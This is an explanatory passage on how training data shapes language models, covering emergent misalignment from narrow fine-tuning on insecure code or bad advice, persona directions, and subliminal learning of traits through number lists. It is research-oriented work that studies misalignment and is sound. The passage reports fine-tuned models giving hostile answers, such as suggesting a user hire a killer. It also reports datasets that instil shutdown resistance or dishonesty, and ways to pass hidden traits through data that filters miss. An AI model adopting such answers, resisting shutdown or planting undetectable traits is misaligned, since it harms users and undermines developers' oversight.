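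Retraining a model without a particular source can show that the source caused the model to learn a pattern, but retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. A fair comparison also needs several runs, because the random seed alone can change a model's answers. If removing the source changes nothing, the original model may still have learned the pattern from it, because the retrained model could have learned the same pattern from other documents.

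Influence estimates try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. For a trained model with weights $w$, removing one of $m$ training examples, $z$, changes the loss on a test example $t$ by approximately

$$\frac1m\,\nabla_w\mathrm{loss}(t)^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_w\mathrm{loss}(z),$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The two gradients show whether the examples push the weights in similar directions, and $H^{-1}$ allows for how strongly the rest of the data holds the weights in place. A positive result means that the training example helped with the test example.

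The same method also estimates how the weights change. Suppose a model has a single weight and learns the average of 100 numbers, which is 5. If one of the numbers is 15, the method predicts that removing it would lower the average by 0.100, and the true figure is 0.101. The estimate is much harder to make for a deep network, because the loss may have many dips, $H$ is far too large to compute exactly, and retraining could lead to quite different weights. Influence estimates are therefore most useful for finding candidate documents, which retraining can then test. They can also miss a pattern that thousands of documents share, since removing any one of them would change very little.

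Text search takes less compute and only requires access to the training data. It can show whether and how often a phrase appeared, but not that the model learned a behaviour from it. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty strengthens the evidence, as with the shifts of 12 and 13. When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to use substitutes, such as the number of public code repositories. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on programming languages with 340 to over 60,000 times fewer of these than Python.

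Such counts do not always predict performance. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on the results of policy studies and found no significant link between accuracy and a study's number of citations (p = 0.84). Accuracy was only 39% on a famous experiment that fined parents for collecting their children late from daycare. The researchers conclude that models generally have this knowledge but fail to use it when a result conflicts with intuition. Citations are only a rough measure of how often a study appears in training text, so the finding does not rule out an effect of frequency.

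A model that trains on many billions of tokens can still learn a pattern that appears in only a few hundred documents.

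## Narrow fine-tuning data that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples can change how it answers unrelated questions. This happens because fine-tuning alters the weights, which the network uses for every prompt, whereas a typing error or faint perturbation in the input affects only one run.

One step of gradient descent on a training example $z$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on any other example $t$ by approximately

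$$-\eta\,\nabla_w\mathrm{loss}(t)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_w\mathrm{loss}(z).$$

The step leaves $t$ unchanged only if the two gradients are perpendicular. Random directions in a space of millions of weights are nearly perpendicular, but gradients from real text are less so. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the first update of fine-tuning with the direction that most favours harmful answers over harmless ones on unrelated subjects. In a model with 14 billion weights, the cosine similarity was about 0.02 whether the fine-tuning data was insecure code or ordinary chat, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. One step therefore has little effect on unrelated answers, but hundreds of steps in similar directions can add up to a large effect.

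The fine-tuning data can be tiny compared with the rest of the training data. At 500 tokens each, 6,000 examples would contain 3 million tokens, and Olmo 3's pre-training text is about two million times as large. The examples influence the model out of proportion to their size because it trains on them last and they all push the weights in similar directions.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

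The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained a security flaw with no comment or warning. One answer, for example, copied a file as requested but also gave every user of the computer permission to change it.

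The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as expected. Betley and colleagues also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, including what it would wish for, how to make money quickly, whom it would invite to dinner and what it would do as ruler of the world. Unexpectedly, it gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones that its developers did not intend, 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model told a bored user to try expired medicines and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer.

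The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions. Nadaf notes that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. The rate also depends on the model. After the same kind of training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models from the same company hardly ever did.

Betley and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but did not show the same broad misalignment as the insecure-code models. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests yet gave harmful answers to harmless ones, so fine-tuning had not simply removed their refusals.

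The effect also does not require the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. The team fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one with assistant training and one without. The version without it answered every question with code, so the team placed their questions inside a web program for the model to complete. It then gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than the assistant version. This comparison is rough, because an answer containing malicious code can count as both the trained behaviour and broader misalignment.

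Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Language models generated most of these datasets. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also used answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public website. Training on either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted answers caused less. Some of the effect may therefore arise because fine-tuning on almost any narrow material can weaken earlier safety training.

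### The same code for a security course

Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment to test whether insecure code causes broad misalignment regardless of what the user requested. They kept the same answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a computer security course. Training on these examples did not produce similar broad misalignment, and neither did training on secure code.

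The insecure code alone therefore does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that the result depends on the intent the examples imply. An assistant appears malicious or careless if it secretly puts a flaw in someone's program, but it is being helpful if it supplies a flawed program for a lesson.

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. If a reader tries to judge from some code whether its author is malicious or helpful, the odds are

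$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{code})}{P(\text{helpful}\mid\text{code})}=\frac{P(\text{code}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{code}\mid\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}.$$

Suppose a malicious author leaves a flaw in 80% of programs and a helpful author leaves one in 10%. Each flawed program then makes the odds that its author is malicious 8 times higher, and seven of them turn odds of one to a million into about two to one. If the user asked for the flaw, both authors would include it almost every time, so each program would multiply the odds by a number close to 1, and even 6,000 examples would barely move them. According to the intent hypothesis, gradient descent changes the model much as this evidence would change a reader's mind, although it does not calculate the odds.

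The control result may have a simpler explanation. An explicit request for insecure code makes that code easier to predict, so the loss starts lower and training may change the weights less. Nadaf's measurements of the first training step suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When Nadaf introduced the bad examples with a statement that made the behaviour unsurprising, the first update pointed less towards misaligned answers, even after a correction for the update's size. A second test compared the same insecure code with and without an educational request. Without the request, the first update favoured misaligned answers more in 69% of groups of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that both versions shared.

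But the difference did not carry over to the finished models' answers. In Nadaf's runs with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. The control result therefore holds for GPT-4o but did not reproduce in this smaller model, where misalignment was weak in both cases.

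### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century voice

Harmless data can also change a model broadly. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and others, 2025). Each training example paired a request for a bird's name with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 answered questions on other subjects as if it lived in the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in models with public weights.

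The examples fit at least two rules equally well. The narrow rule is to use old names for birds and otherwise answer as before. The broad rule is to write like someone from the 19th century. All the examples are about birds, so none contradicts the broad rule. As with other underspecified tasks, the model's inductive bias determines which rule it learns, and here that bias includes everything the model learned in pre-training. Text that uses Audubon's outdated names is likely to be old in other ways too, so a model may already represent the period as a whole and need only a small change to adopt it.

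Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for more datasets of this kind. They produced 6,575 that read like ordinary fine-tuning data but caused one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers were asked to predict which behaviour a dataset would cause, they were right in 63% of trials on 64 datasets, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so these results do not measure how predictable ordinary datasets are. Such effects also occur by accident. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that business-skills data used to train its model Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

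### A persona that existed before fine-tuning

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that a language model already represents what kind of character is speaking, and uses the same representation on every subject. Training on bad advice about one subject would shift this representation and so change the model's behaviour on all the others. Betley and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoders to find a "toxic persona" feature. In that work, training on insecure code strengthened the feature, and unrelated questions then activated it.

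Nadaf looked for such a representation before any harmful fine-tuning. The method runs a model twice on the same response, once after instructions that describe the speaker as reckless and once after instructions that describe the same speaker as cautious. Because the response is identical, any difference between the hidden states must come from the description. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and extracted the main directions of difference for each. The average overlap between subjects was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space.

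Nadaf then removed these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the operation is

$$h\leftarrow h-UU^{\mathsf T}h.$$

Removing the persona directions leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. In ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. This fell to 0.0% with the persona directions removed, but was 27.5% when the same number of random directions were removed instead. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training, also produced misaligned answers. The stronger the addition, the higher the rate, up to 45.4%.

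This evidence is strong because the experiments both increase and decrease the proposed cause, and compare each change with a random one. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The procedure may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, instead of blocking the spread from one subject to others. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

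The effect also depended on when Nadaf removed the directions. Removing them only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, reduced misalignment by about 36%. The persona directions may be necessary for the behaviour to form, but a trained model may also express it in other ways. All these measurements come from one model that had already received assistant training, so they do not show whether pre-training created the directions.

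### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the persona account overstates how uniform the change is. They used the model's hidden states from before the harmful fine-tuning to measure how close each test prompt was to the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with only −0.07 in the models without harmful training.

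The figure is high partly because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the best result. Scores for individual prompts are harder to predict. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict each prompt's alignment score separately, again from hidden states before the narrow fine-tuning. They measured how strongly each prompt's hidden state pointed along 150 directions and fitted a regression to the later scores. On prompts left out of the fitting, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. Hidden states from the pre-trained model, before it was trained as an assistant, predicted the scores about as well.

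These findings show that the answers depend partly on how the model represented each prompt beforehand. They count against the idea that fine-tuning turns the model into an equally bad character everywhere, but a persona could still be involved, because prompts that resemble the training data might activate it more strongly. Li and colleagues also report that harmfulness showed no such relation to distance when they instructed a model to act as an evil persona without fine-tuning it.

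The format of the training data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell in both cases, by 52.5% on average. Distance alone doesn't easily explain the drop for insecure code, since rewriting it as advice should have brought the examples closer to ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues found a related effect when testing their insecure-code models. Asking for answers in the form of a Python program made misaligned answers more frequent, even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked the original questions.

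Li and colleagues also compared the directions in which different datasets shift the hidden states. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

This limits Nadaf's finding that three fine-tuned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. All three had trained on advice, so the similarity may partly reflect the common format. The removal experiment is less open to this objection, because Nadaf took the persona directions from a model without harmful training and used code as one of the four subjects.

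Researchers may also be able to predict how far a trait spreads from how strongly a model shows it on the training subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the two rates often follow a simple relation across models and training settings. If $p$ is the rate on the training subject and $q$ the rate on another subject, then

$$\Phi_N^{-1}(q)\approx a+b\,\Phi_N^{-1}(p),$$

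where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $\Phi_N^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. This describes the spread without identifying its cause.

### The broad solution as the easier one

A second explanation, which concerns gradient descent more than characters, is that changing the model's behaviour everywhere may be easier than changing it only on the training subject. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), which summarises this argument, Soligo and colleagues found that different harmful datasets lead to a shared direction for general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than a narrow one, reaches a lower loss, and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pre-training text.

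A small example shows how a broad solution can be easier to reach than a narrow one. Suppose a model's tendency to answer harmfully is a weighted sum of two features. The first equals 1 on every prompt, and the second equals 0.5 on coding prompts and 0 elsewhere. Training has to raise the sum to 1 on coding prompts. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to its feature's value on those prompts and ends with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, since $0.8\times1+0.4\times0.5=1$. The sum on all other prompts is then 0.8, even though training targeted only coding prompts. Weights of 0 and 2 would raise the sum only on coding prompts, but they are more than twice as far from the starting point.

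The example also suggests adding harmless answers on other subjects as a remedy, since they would penalise the first weight and push the model towards the narrow solution. This fits an experiment that Betley and colleagues cite, in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a different training schedule could lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while varying the learning-rate schedule. None produced a clearly better-aligned model with a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the model fitted the narrow data more closely. This is consistent with the broad solution being easy to reach, but they tried only a few schedules, and other methods might find a narrow solution.

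This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since a persona that already affects every subject would be one reason the broad change is small. But it doesn't require a persona, because any feature that is active on most prompts could have the same effect.

### Overlapping features and pre-training documents

A third explanation comes from superposition, the storage of features in overlapping directions. If the direction for insecure code overlaps with directions for other harmful behaviour, strengthening it also strengthens the others. Reddy and colleagues credit this geometric account to Minegishi and colleagues, and present it as a complement to the persona account. On this view, the broad change in behaviour comes from many separate overlaps and does not require a single representation of character. If the account is right, datasets whose features overlap more with harmful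 features should cause more misalignment.

Other researchers have traced the persona features to pre-training documents. According to Reddy and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues found that text laid out as instructions and responses, or with phrasing typical of a language model, was especially important for turning these features into misaligned behaviour. If so, emergent misalignment may come partly from documents that resemble an assistant's conversations, as well as from stories about villains or discussions of crime. Betley and colleagues' model without assistant training also became misaligned, which points to pre-training as a source, although developers may already include assistant-like conversations at that stage.

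Narrow examples that make a model behave harmfully on other subjects should push its weights in some of the same directions as harmful text does, whatever the mechanism. Reddy and colleagues tested this on the 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones. For each example, they measured how closely its gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers that a fine-tuned model had given to unrelated questions. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

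The connection is therefore detectable in both models but weak in one. Reddy and colleagues obtained these figures from models that had already become misaligned. Fine-tuning may have brought the gradients closer together, so the connection may have been weaker beforehand.

### Uneven effects and mixed measures

Emergent misalignment varies greatly from question to question. Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and the rate per group ranged from zero to nearly half. An average can hide this variation, and a few well-chosen questions can make the effect look larger or smaller than it is. Nadaf also cites a study by Schreiber and Goldstein in which the effect largely failed to reproduce across models with public weights.

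The scoring adds further uncertainty. Most studies have a language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is about 50 or higher. When Li and colleagues compared a similar grader with human scores on 200 answers, the rank correlation was 0.60, so such scores are useful for comparing large groups of answers but unreliable for a single answer.

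In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues introduced a benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* to address two problems with relying on a single misalignment rate. The first is that the rate can mix different effects. A model that gives dangerous advice may have become malicious, but it may also have lost some of its knowledge or be repeating what it learned on the training subject. The second is that two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. In earlier work they cite, models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to make harmful recommendations.

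One benchmark scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items. It leaves out items on the subject of the training data and also measures coherence, refusals and general ability. For twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets, the researchers trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, to show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. Across eight models, fine-tuned versions with nearly the same overall rate could differ substantially in the eight separate scores. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

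Domingues and colleagues also point out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different data, models and training settings, so nobody can tell which predicts best. A good first step would be to test advice and insecure code, where the results disagree, in the same model. If a persona that existed before fine-tuning causes the spread, removing Nadaf's directions should prevent misalignment from both kinds of data. If removing them worked only for advice, the spread from insecure code would need another explanation.

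## Traits passed on through data that seems unrelated

A careful reader could find the flaws in the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. In subliminal learning, however, a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can acquire a fondness for owls or a tendency to give harmful answers from lists of numbers.

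### From a teacher's numbers to a student's preference

In the experiment, the researchers turn one copy of a language model into a "teacher", for example with a system prompt, which is instructions the model reads before each user's message. Here the prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls. The researchers ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without ever showing it the instruction about owls.

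In tests with a GPT-4.1 model as both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite gave those answers 12% of the time, so training on number lists alone does not explain the preference.

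Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. It also passed through written reasoning about mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that was harmless and reached the right answer. Students of a misaligned teacher still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. The news report *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) quotes one of the harmful answers in its headline.

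Filtering might have missed some clues to the traits, so Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and also asked language models to detect the traits in the data. Neither method reliably found anything.

Such clues do matter in a related experiment called phantom transfer, where the teacher answers ordinary requests in words. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) examined data from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", which hints at the subject without naming it. In one comparison, students named Catholicism about half as often when the researchers generated new data and filtered it with a different model. Lists of numbers leave much less room for such hints.

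### Why the base model matters

Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on its traits to a student based on the same model, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. This suggests that the numbers didn't contain a clue with a general meaning, since any capable model should be able to learn from one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because both started from the same partly trained model.

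Networks of different designs could learn from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled photographs, but the patterns in the numbers seem to depend mostly on the weights of the model that generated them. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student named it in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

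### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that start from the same weights. Suppose the student has weights $w_0$ and the teacher has weights $w_0+u$, where $u$ is a small gradient step on the teacher's own objective, such as naming owls. For an input $x$, their outputs differ by about $G(x)u$, where $G(x)$ is the Jacobian with respect to the weights instead of the inputs. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $v=\eta\,\mathbb{E}[G(x)^{\mathsf T}G(x)]\,u$, and therefore

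$$u\cdot v=\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|G(x)u\|^2\big]\ge 0.$$

An average of squares is never negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, whichever inputs the researchers choose. Moving along $u$ lowers the loss on the teacher's objective, so to a first approximation, a small enough step cannot make the student worse at that objective. The student moves towards liking owls even if every input is a list of numbers.

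The guarantee covers the direction of the step but not its size. Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's step is $u=(0.1,\,0)$, and the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are 1 and 2. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by 0.1, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the student moves by $(0.01,\,0.02)$. The student's first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's, but its second weight, which the teacher did not change, moves twice as far as its first.

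If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ mainly for reasons unrelated to $u$, and the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues tested the principle on a small digit classifier. As Feng and colleagues describe the set-up, the network has ten class logits and three extra outputs with no assigned purpose. The teacher learns to classify digits through the ten logits. The student is trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to classify digits.

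In a similar experiment, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports 75.16% accuracy for a student that shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.52%, about the level of guessing, for one that did not. The first student's individual training steps were noisy, but on average they improved its digit classification.

Fine-tuning a language model departs from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers a single small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared starting weights. Developers also usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, which can make $u\cdot v$ negative.

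The owl experiment departs from the theorem in a more basic way, because researchers created its teacher with a system prompt, which does not change any weights. The teacher and student therefore start with identical weights, and $u$ is zero. The theorem applies directly only when researchers create the teacher by training it, as they did in the digit experiment.

### What carries the trait

One proposed explanation is that particular words are linked to particular numbers, which Zur, Loftus and colleagues call token entanglement in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. These links arise because a language model has far more tokens than hidden dimensions, so the tokens' output directions overlap. Suppose the directions for "owl" and "087" have equal length and a cosine of 0.04. A shift along the owl direction that raises the logit for "owl" by 5 then raises the logit for "087" by 0.2, which makes "087"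 about 22% more likely. The teacher writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same may also become more likely to say "owl".

Some evidence supports this proposal. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), the trait was a favourite number, and the researchers set the number's overlap with other tokens by hand. Except at extreme values, the student picked up more of the preference when the overlap was greater.

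But overlap cannot be the whole explanation. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which students still acquired the trait after the researchers excluded entangled tokens from the training data. They also observe that a student that favours cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had simply made the word "cat" more likely, the student should have named it more often as both its favourite and its least favourite.

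*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four things that "entanglement" can mean. An animal and a number may become more likely together, their output directions may be similar, a hidden state may contain enough information to identify the animal, or that hidden state may control the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others.

Schrodi and colleagues proposed a different carrier, which they call divergence tokens. At most points in a list, a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write the same next token. They differ at only a few points, for instance where two candidates are nearly tied and the instruction determines which one is chosen. Nief and colleagues report that leaving these tokens out of the loss eliminated the effect. This shows which tokens carry the signal, but not how a few unusual digits lead to a preference for an animal.

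Blank and colleagues try to explain that step with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's hidden states. They found that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar one. Students acquired almost none of the trait when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, but they acquired it when the researchers added the vector to a teacher with no such instruction.

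This account also helps connect the theorem to the owl experiment. Adding a fixed vector to a hidden state has the same effect as changing a layer's biases, so a teacher with a system prompt behaves roughly like one whose weights have changed slightly.

If this account is right, a trait should pass to the student only if its vector can produce the trait directly. Across 16 animals, the rate at which the vector produced the preference and the rate at which the student acquired it had a correlation of 0.752. Blank and colleagues found that for four animals, including rabbits and frogs, the vector had no effect on the model's answers and the student did not acquire the preference. But Feng and colleagues later passed on preferences for rabbits and frogs using different training settings. They measured the preference differently, but their result suggests that some apparent failures came from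 the settings and not from the trait.

Training on numbers may shift a model's preferences even when no teacher generated them. In preliminary work, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They estimated how much each number would push the model towards naming a chosen animal, then left selected numbers out of the loss. This changed which animal the models named as their favourite. The most effective numbers varied between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. That variation would help explain why a teacher's numbers have little effect on an unrelated student.

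### Fine-tuning with few directions

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes fine-tuning cheaper. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a matrix $W_0$. LoRA keeps $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change to $W_0$ can have, and $\alpha$ scales the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, but LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers for it, or 0.4% as many.

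Nief and colleagues varied the rank while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists per dataset. The table shows how often students named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 35.3% | 71.9% | 29.3% |
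| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 22.0% |

For each animal, the effect was strongest at an intermediate rank, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They suggest that a model can fit the numbers either by learning their distribution directly or by adopting the preference that produced them, and that some ranks lead it to adopt the preference.

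### A preference that depends on a name

The students' preferences also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues compared this prompt with an empty one and with a version that used the names "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI" instead. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf after training at rank 8.

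| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf in almost every answer under that prompt and in almost none under the Qwen prompt, though its weights and the questions were the same in both tests. The other two students named the wolf in 18% to 19% of answers under the ChatGPT prompt. That rate changed little with the rank or the prompt used in training, so the ChatGPT prompt itself, rather than the trait, may make the wolf a more common answer.

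The wolf result is an extreme case, and no prompt worked well for every animal. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested with the ChatGPT prompt at rank 8, students named the cat and the owl in only 0.6% of answers each, and the eagle in 5.6%. A prompt that named Claude and Anthropic raised the wolf rate to as much as 75.8%, but the cat rate never rose above 2.6%.

Nief and colleagues switched LoRA's added matrices on and off at individual tokens to find where the preference came from. The student showed most of the effect when the matrices were active only at "Qwen" in the default prompt, and very little when they were active everywhere except there. The name had appeared in every training example, so changing the hidden states at that point could influence every list of numbers. At test time, the same name in the prompt causes the same change, and attention carries it to the answer.

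In this case, training gave the student a preference that nobody wrote into the data, and a small edit to the prompt determines whether it appears. The edit has a large effect because the student learned a link between the name and the wolf that the original model did not have. A developer who tested this student only with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had no preference for wolves.

### Whether LoRA is to blame

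Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, which may have caused the effect to rise and then fall as rank increased. Feng and colleagues point out that low ranks need larger learning rates. They found the same rise and fall when they repeated the comparison with the shared learning rate, but when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256.

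Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait if the student had enough data. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student at rank 1 named the cat in 87% of answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in only 3%. But with a million lists from an owl-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student showed the teacher's preference at a rate of 86%. Repeating the same lists was less effective than adding new ones. Students at high ranks showed less of the trait after 40 passes through 10,000 lists than after two passes through 25,800.

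Feng and colleagues attribute these results to regularisation, which favours simpler solutions. A student with a lot of freedom and little data can memorise the lists, but one with less freedom, or with too many lists to memorise, does better to adopt the one change that helps predict all of them. More data and weight decay had a similar effect in modular addition. An experiment with penalties on the size of LoRA's matrices supports the explanation. At rank 128 with 10,000 lists, the student never named the cat when trained without a penalty, but named it in about 80% of answers when trained with one.

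A remaining weakness of this comparison is that Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that produced the strongest trait. When they picked the rate with the lowest loss on new number lists, as a developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still declined with rank, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly appeared at any rank. Full fine-tuning also did not pass on a more complex trait, answering in French when a question contained a woman's name, at any learning rate they tried.

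Full fine-tuning can therefore also produce subliminal learning, so it is too strong to call the effect a LoRA artefact, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce from small datasets. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports that the effect in another Qwen model barely weakened between LoRA ranks 8 and 256, and that fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that favoured cats still generated images of cats more often than the original model did.

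Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results cannot settle the question, because they come from GPT models fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. The results fit Nief and colleagues' claim if the service uses LoRA, but contradict it if the service adjusts all the weights.

Training on the same lists of numbers can leave one student unchanged and give another a strong preference, depending on the settings. This limits what anyone can learn by inspecting the data, so Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of model-generated data consider how developers will train on it.
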